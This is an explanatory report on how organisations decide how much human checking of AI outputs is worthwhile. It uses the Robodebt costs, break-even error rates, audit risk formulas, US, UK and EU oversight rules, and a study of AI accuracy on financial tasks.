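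The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives the expected savings as A$1.5 billion and lists costs including A$971 million across government agencies and A$30 million for the Royal Commission. In 2020, the government decided to cancel all debts based on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator. Victims received another A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 class action settlement.

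Documents that the Royal Commission made public led to a further claim. The government agreed to a new settlement in 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the A$112 million. The new amount consists of up to A$475 million for compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered.

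The agencies' costs, the inquiry and the two settlements add up to as much as A$1.66 billion, almost exactly what the government had hoped to save. This total is rough because it combines several sources, and it excludes refunds of money that people never owed.

It also excludes most of what the victims lost. Some borrowed money or drew on their pensions to pay. The judge wrote that no amount of money could ever be adequate, and he noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. Some bereaved relatives can claim under the new settlement.

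### Why firms may check too little

Private firms can have the same incentive in a milder form. Suppose an error costs $2,000, of which the firm pays $500 and its customers pay the rest. If a review costs $40 and catches 80% of errors, it reduces total costs when more than 2.5% of outputs are wrong, but it saves the firm money only when more than 10% are wrong. At a 5% error rate, a review prevents $80 of losses on average, but the firm would have paid only $20 of that, so it skips the $40 review.

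Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this idea. In their model, firms use AI for any task where it costs less than a person. They have people verify the result only if the cost is within a verification budget. As computing gets cheaper, AI takes on more tasks, while the supply of experienced people grows slowly. More and more work is then cheap to produce but too expensive to check. The harm from this work is

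> amount of AI work × share that nobody verifies × share that departs from what people wanted

With 1,000 units of AI work, 40% of it unverified and 10% of that not what people wanted, 40 units are harmful.

A firm in the model increases its checking until

> cost of a little more checking = share of the harm that the firm pays for × harm that the extra checking prevents

If the firm's share of the harm is zero, it does no checking. Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking helps others, for example by producing better tools and exposing common failures, and that firms have no reason to pay for this benefit. In their equation, making firms pay for all the harm solves the whole problem. That seems too optimistic, because a firm that pays for all of its own errors still gains nothing when competitors learn from its checking.

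Cutting training creates another cost that the firm doesn't bear. In the model, people gain the experience to check AI by doing routine work or practising in simulations. If AI takes over the routine work and total practice falls by half, experience eventually falls by half, and every check costs twice as much at unchanged wages. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their salaries now, but the whole profession shares the later shortage of reviewers.

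The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given instead of estimating them. They only sketch how firms choose their budgets, and plan to develop that analysis in a later version. They also assume that when AI checks AI, shared blind spots make the problem much worse. *Anchor and Check* provides evidence that shared errors exist but does not establish how much worse they make the problem.

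Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost of checking may also exaggerate the problem in finance. It makes the cost proportional to how long the truth takes to emerge, because the person who approves the work is responsible for it until then. But a reviewer can find the mistake in the landlord's return in minutes, even if the tax authority takes two years. The formula suits a sales forecast or a long-term investment better. They also list Zillow Offers as an early example of hidden risk, although Zillow paid for its own pricing mistakes. They do expect firms to hire expert checkers where failure is expensive for the firm, including in financial services.

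### Liability and insurance

If a firm has to compensate the people its errors harm, it counts more of their losses when weighing errors against the cost of review. Some rules already have this effect, such as the US penalties for tax preparers. Others, such as Fannie Mae's value acceptance, have the opposite effect.

Liability gives firms less incentive to prevent errors when few victims claim. If only one in four recovers the $2,000, the firm's expected cost is $500 per victim, and a court would have to award each successful claimant $8,000 to restore the full incentive. Payment can also come late. The last Robodebt claims are due to be paid by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Taxpayers will pay them, not the ministers and officials who ran the scheme.

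A small firm may be unable to pay for a large loss. Suppose Firm B has only $200,000. Its 1% chance of a $5 million loss then costs its owners an expected $2,000 instead of $50,000, and the victims bear the other $48,000. The owners would still check three files, because sampling is cheap. But they would reject a $20,000 control that prevented the loss, even though it would save an expected $50,000.

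Compulsory insurance could correct this, because the insurer would have to pay the $5 million and would charge at least $50,000 a year for the risk. It could charge less if the firm checked five files from every batch. Catalini and colleagues expect AI suppliers to sell results with a promise to pay for failures, and so to compete on how much risk they can carry. Their argument is theoretical and does not use data on premiums or claims. They also warn that a few large firms might dominate such a market, and that insurers would need standard incident reports and records of what the AI did.

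Shared errors are the hardest risk to insure. If an insurer covers 1,000 firms like Firm B and their disasters are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, and $100 million would cover them in more than 99% of years. If all 1,000 firms use the same model and it applies the same rule wrongly at all of them, the insurer owes $5 billion at once. Claims average $50 million a year in both cases. An insurer that can't tell which case it faces has good reason to cap its payments or exclude such errors, and customers would then bear the largest losses again.

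## How organisations set the level of oversight

A firm that can't insure against its largest errors has to control them through its oversight level. Most oversight levels combine four rules:

| Rule | What people check | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval of every output | Everything, before it takes effect | The error rate is unknown or above break-even, or one error could do damage that nobody can undo |
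| Review of flagged outputs | Outputs with low confidence scores, large amounts or unusual features | The error rate is above break-even for flagged outputs and below it for the rest |
| Sample checks | A random sample, usually soon after the outputs take effect | The error rate is below break-even everywhere but might change, and errors are cheap to reverse |
| Monitoring after the fact | Totals, complaints and results | Errors are cheap and come to light by themselves |

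US bank supervisors use "human-in-the-loop" to mean that a person approves an output before it takes effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), "human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. A manager's monthly reading of a complaints report does not meet either definition.

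Whether people should check an output before or after it takes effect depends on how much of the damage they can undo afterwards. The earlier $40 review, which catches 80% of errors that cost $2,000 each, breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%. If people review outputs a week after they take effect and can by then avoid only a quarter of the loss, the break-even rate rises to 10%. A bookkeeper can move a laptop purchase to the right account a week later at no extra cost, but a payment to a fraudster may be gone within the hour.

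But checking first delays the outputs. If the delay costs $5 per output and 4% of outputs are wrong, checking first is better only when more than about 8% of the $64 loss that review prevents per output would become unavoidable before a later check.

### Invoice posting, from full review to sampling

In a hypothetical example, a company's AI posts 500 invoices a week. Reviewing an invoice costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. An ordinary error, such as a wrong account code, costs $50, so review breaks even when 5% of invoices contain such an error.

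The company starts with full review because it doesn't know the AI's error rate. An audit of the AI's original postings then finds that 6% are wrong, so the company keeps full review.

After a few months of better instructions, the error rate falls to 3% overall, but it is 12% for the fifth of invoices that are handwritten, come from new suppliers or exceed $10,000. An audit of 400 of the other invoices finds three errors, or 0.75%. The true rate for that group could be as high as 1.9%, still well below 5%, so the company now reviews only the higher-risk fifth.

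Later, the auditor finds eight errors in 400 flagged invoices. That is an error rate of 2%, and the true rate could be as high as 3.6%, so reviewing even flagged invoices costs more than it saves. The company switches to reviewing a random sample of 50 invoices a week.

| Invoices wrong | Level chosen | Reviews in four weeks | Cost of reviews | Loss from remaining errors | Total | Total with full review |
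| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | Full review | 2,000 | $4,000 | $1,200 | $5,200 | $5,200 |
| 3% | Flagged invoices | 400 | $800 | $1,080 | $1,880 | $4,600 |
| 1% | Weekly sample | 200 | $400 | $920 | $1,320 | $4,200 |

At an error rate of 1%, checking nothing would cost even less, at $1,000. Sampling costs $320 more but gives early warning if errors rise. If the company returns to full review whenever a weekly sample contains three or more errors, it will do so needlessly about once in 130 weeks. If the error rate jumps to 10%, sampling will trigger full review in the first week 77% of the time and within two weeks 95% of the time. Each week at 10% costs an extra $2,250, so sampling pays for itself if it shortens such failures by a total of about two weeks a year. Sampling is worse at catching a slow decline, because at an error rate of 5% only about a third of weekly samples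 would contain three or more errors.

Payments to the wrong bank account need a separate rule. If one such payment costs $5,000, the break-even rate is 0.05%, and the company would need nearly 6,000 unflagged invoices, about 15 weeks' worth, without such an error to show that the AI's error rate is lower. It's simpler to have a person approve every change to a supplier's bank details, however good the AI gets at account codes.

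### What sends the process back

A bad sample is one reason to return to full review. A single payment to the wrong account is another, even if the error rate looks fine. The company should also resume full review when the invoices change, for example after it buys a business with different suppliers.

Updates are easy to miss because the software looks the same afterwards. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a one-off validation may not be enough when a supplier changes the model or somebody edits its instructions. After an update, the company could require the AI to process 59 invoices without an error, which would show that its error rate is below 5%. But an AI with an error rate of 1% would pass that test only 55% of the time. If the company checks 153 invoices and allows up to three errors, the evidence is just as strong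 and the same AI would pass 93% of the time. The larger test costs $306.

The last reason for oversight is that an AI may do something outside its job. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), US examiners may treat this as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The company therefore has to write down in advance which actions the AI may take alone, which need approval and when it has to stop. These limits need to be specific enough to test, such as "may post invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers" rather than "helps with accounts payable".

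Under these rules, the company reduces its checks only after months of evidence but increases them after one bad week. That's reasonable, because in Lijo's model overrating the AI costs more than underrating it by the same factor.

### The audit risk model

Auditors have their own formula for turning a tolerated risk into an amount of checking:

> audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

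*Audit risk* is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. *Inherent risk* is the chance that such a misstatement arises. *Control risk* is the chance that the company's own checks miss it. *Detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it too, which equals 100% minus the detection rate of those tests.

The auditor can't change the company's risks during the audit, so the auditor estimates them, picks a tolerable audit risk and works out how much detection risk that leaves. Suppose the inherent risk is 80%, the control risk 50% and the tolerable audit risk 5%. The detection risk can then be at most 5% ÷ (80% × 50%), or 12.5%.

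The next step is to turn 12.5% into a number of invoices. In the earlier example of monetary-unit sampling, the company had £4 million of purchase invoices and the auditor would tolerate £100,000 of overstatement. An overstatement of that size affects one pound in 40, so the number of selections needed is

> 40 × ln(1 ÷ detection risk)

| How well the company checks its AI's postings | Control risk | Highest detection risk allowed | Selections |
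| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thoroughly | 20% | 31% | 47 |
| Partly | 50% | 12.5% | 84 |
| Not at all | 100% | 6.25% | 111 |

The 120 selections in the earlier example came from treating both of the company's risks as 100%. A company that stops reviewing its AI's postings saves staff time, but its auditor has to test more than twice as many selections and will probably charge for the extra work.

Multiplying the risks gives the correct audit risk only if each one accounts for what the previous check missed. Suppose the company and its auditor check invoices with similar AI models, and the auditor's model misses half of the errors that the company's model missed. The detection risk is then 50% instead of 12.5%, and the audit risk is 20% instead of 5%.

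The model also gives no basis for the 5%. In this example, each further selection reduces the remaining audit risk by about a fortieth, which at 5% is 0.125 percentage points. If testing a selection costs £50, stopping at 5% is worthwhile only if a missed misstatement costs about £40,000. If it would cost £400,000, the auditor should continue until the risk is 0.5%, which takes 176 selections when the control risk is 50%. In practice, auditors mostly rate these risks as low, medium or high, so few of them could say what cost of a missed misstatement their tolerance implies.

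Auditors also use AI. In June 2025, the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, published guidance on AI in audits and a review of the six largest audit firms. The review found that the firms didn't formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without that measurement, a firm can't know how much a new tool changes its detection risk.

### What US bank rules require

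An organisation may have to do more checking than it would choose by comparing the cost of errors with the cost of review. US tax preparers owe their clients due diligence even when errors are rare, and mortgage lenders must test random samples of their automated valuations. The general guidance on bank models is looser.

From 2011, the main US guidance on model risk management was a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on SR 11-7, so some internal policies may still cite it.

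The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, ties the amount of oversight to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and on how much its output affects the bank's decisions. (This isn't materiality in the accounting sense.) If a model is immaterial, a bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material. More material models need more rigorous testing by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get changes made.

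SR 26-2 is mainly about validation, or testing whether a model works as expected, usually before its first use. A validated model can then produce large numbers of outputs that nobody reviews. The guidance also suggests comparing outputs with real results and monitoring the model as conditions change.

The guidance has large gaps. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor management of model risk. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules, so a system like Robodebt wouldn't count as a model.

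The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI. On 4 November it gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. Its main idea is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

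The OCC's framework includes an example that sorts AI uses into four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest tier as AI that people control and that exposes no customer or financial data. AI in the top tier has considerable autonomy and could affect customers or money. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. The factors for choosing a tier include how reversible a decision is, which also determines whether people should check it beforehand or afterwards.

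The OCC's AI supervisory framework doesn't specify how many outputs a bank should check. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC sets no compulsory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. The OCC also doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, though a bank that ignores it may have a difficult time at its next examination.

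### The UK and the EU

In the UK, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models for capital requirements. The Bank expects them to sort models into tiers by materiality and complexity, and to validate the higher tiers more thoroughly. This, too, is oversight of models rather than of each output. SS1/23 gives complexity more weight than the OCC's framework does, so a complex model with modest consequences could rank higher in the UK than in the US.

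The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty of human oversight, but the duty, in Article 14, applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, as Leaseurope notes, and AI that sets prices or assesses risk for individuals' life and health insurance. The list doesn't include posting invoices, forecasting a company's sales or valuing its bonds.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The text published by the European Commission adds that overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias.

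The EU has postponed Article 14 and the other high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 14 indefinitely. That gives lenders a reason to avoid updates, even ones that would reduce errors.

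Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of options, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how effective the oversight is. A checklist can confirm that a lender has a reviewer and a stop button, but someone has to measure the detection rate to find out whether the reviewer notices bad decisions.

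### How much checking a tool needs

In the Bank of England and FCA's 2026 survey, firms with agents that act within predefined rules outnumbered firms with agents that need approval for certain actions by about two to one. US regulators have been asking banks how they approve and monitor agents' actions and whether people remain involved in key decisions, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

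These answers show which controls firms have, but not what the controls cost or how firms chose them. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured part of the cost by testing AI on six kinds of work from regulated financial firms, including copying terms from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances and classifying clients under EU rules. Ahuja tested one leading closed model, one mid-range closed model and two open-weight models. Each model ran in three set-ups, which made 72 combinations of work, model and set-up, and did every task three times.

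Ahuja compared two standards. To pass the *demonstration bar*, the AI had to get everything right on one case in one run, which is roughly what managers see before they approve a project. The *production bar* required at least 99% accuracy across all cases and runs, identical answers when the task was repeated, citations that existed, and confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones. Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration bar, but only 32 of those also passed the production bar. Three of the other 25 failed only because they gave different answers to the same input.

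Accuracy also differed by type of work. Every model copied all the fund terms correctly, but average accuracy was 89% for classifying clients and 80% for reconciliation. One open-weight model was 93% accurate overall but only 32% accurate on reconciliation. It did no better than chance when asked whether the balances agreed, and far worse when asked for the size of the difference.

Ahuja then calculated how much output people would need to check to keep errors below 1% of items. The checking starts with the lowest confidence scores, and the threshold comes from half of the cases and is tested on the other half:

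| Set-up | Accuracy | Share people must check | Error limit held | Time taken by the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the task | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 tests | 9.7 seconds |
| Also cites sources and gives confidence scores | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 tests | 11.9 seconds |
| Then checks its own work | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 tests | 22.1 seconds |

The second row is the most useful, because asking for sources and confidence scores halved the checking and took the AI only about two seconds longer. Checking fell this much even though the confidence scores had an average AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.70 that Ahuja requires for production.

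The 44% in the last row is probably too low. Knowing where every error was, Ahuja calculated that people would have to check at least 47% of this set-up's output. The lower figure suggests that the threshold let too many errors through on some cases. This set-up failed four tests and the second set-up failed three. That difference could easily be luck, although Ahuja calls this the only set-up that failed to hold the error limit.

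Checking 100% of answers, as in the first row, is not always necessary. Without confidence scores, the choice is between checking all the answers and checking none, and checking none can be the right choice. The basic set-up copied every fund term correctly, and a firm that confirmed this on its own documents could move to sampling without confidence scores.

### The ratio of checking to doing

Ahuja argues that AI is worth using when checking an output costs much less than producing it. The paper measures the share of output that people check but not how long checking takes, so estimating the ratio of these costs requires illustrative numbers. If a person checks every output and redoes the wrong ones by hand, as in OpenAI's GDPval calculation, the AI saves time only when the ratio of checking time to the time needed to do the task by hand is below the share of outputs that are right. In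 GDPval, checking took 27% as long as doing the task by hand. This comparison excludes the cost of the AI and of any missed errors.

Copying a set of fund terms by hand might take ten minutes, and checking the AI's copy one minute, or 10% as long. If the AI makes no errors, it saves nine minutes even with a person reviewing everything. Deciding whether a client's unusual deduction is legal might take 60 minutes by hand, and checking the AI's answer 50 minutes, or 83% as long. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking every answer and redoing the wrong ones by hand takes 62 minutes per case on average, so the firm would do better without the AI.

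The ratio shows whether a firm should use AI if it has to check everything. The firm needs the break-even error rate to decide whether to check everything. If it considers only the ratio, it might reject AI for the deductions without asking which deductions need review.

Ahuja's study reports model tests by one independent researcher and contains no data on any firm's wages, review times or losses. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones. The 1% limit comes from professional judgement, not from the cost of an error. It is probably too strict for an error that costs $5 and is far too loose for a wrong bank account.

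### Should a human check be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory review is that nobody knows a new system's error rate. Suppose the company with the invoices thinks its next AI is equally likely to be wrong 1% or 15% of the time. The average is 8%, which is above the 5% break-even rate, so the company should review everything at first. After 100 reviews, it will have found about one error if the rate is 1% and about 12 if the rate is 15%, so it will almost certainly know which rate is correct. This argument supports compulsory review for the first few hundred outputs and after each update, but it is much weaker after two years of audited results.

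Accountability is a more lasting reason for human review. Customers who lose money want someone to answer for the decision, and a person who must sign off on it may take more care. But a firm can make a manager answerable for the whole system without having anyone read each output. Requiring a signature can also shift the blame to a clerk who had no real chance of finding the mistake.

A clerk approving 400 postings in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC's framework recognises that large numbers of approvals, or too little time to intervene, may undermine oversight. A reviewer may need expertise, information, enough time and the authority to reject an output. Article 14's emphasis on awareness of automation bias is less demanding, since people can know about the bias and still approve everything.

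If the clerk spends only a few seconds on each posting, at a cost of 50 cents, and catches 5% of errors that cost $50 each, the review breaks even at an error rate of 20%, four times the rate for the proper $2 review. Such a cursory review can also do harm if the company drops a useful software check because a person has supposedly approved everything.

An organisation can find out which kind of check it has by comparing approvals with an audit. If the audit shows that 60 of 2,000 invoices were wrong and the approvers corrected three, their detection rate is 5%. The approvers may need more time, or the source document next to each figure. If no rule requires them to approve every invoice, the company can instead pay for proper reviews of only the 400 flagged invoices. Those reviews would cost $800 and correct about 38 errors, whereas approving all 2,000 invoices at 50 cents each costs $1,000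 and corrects three.
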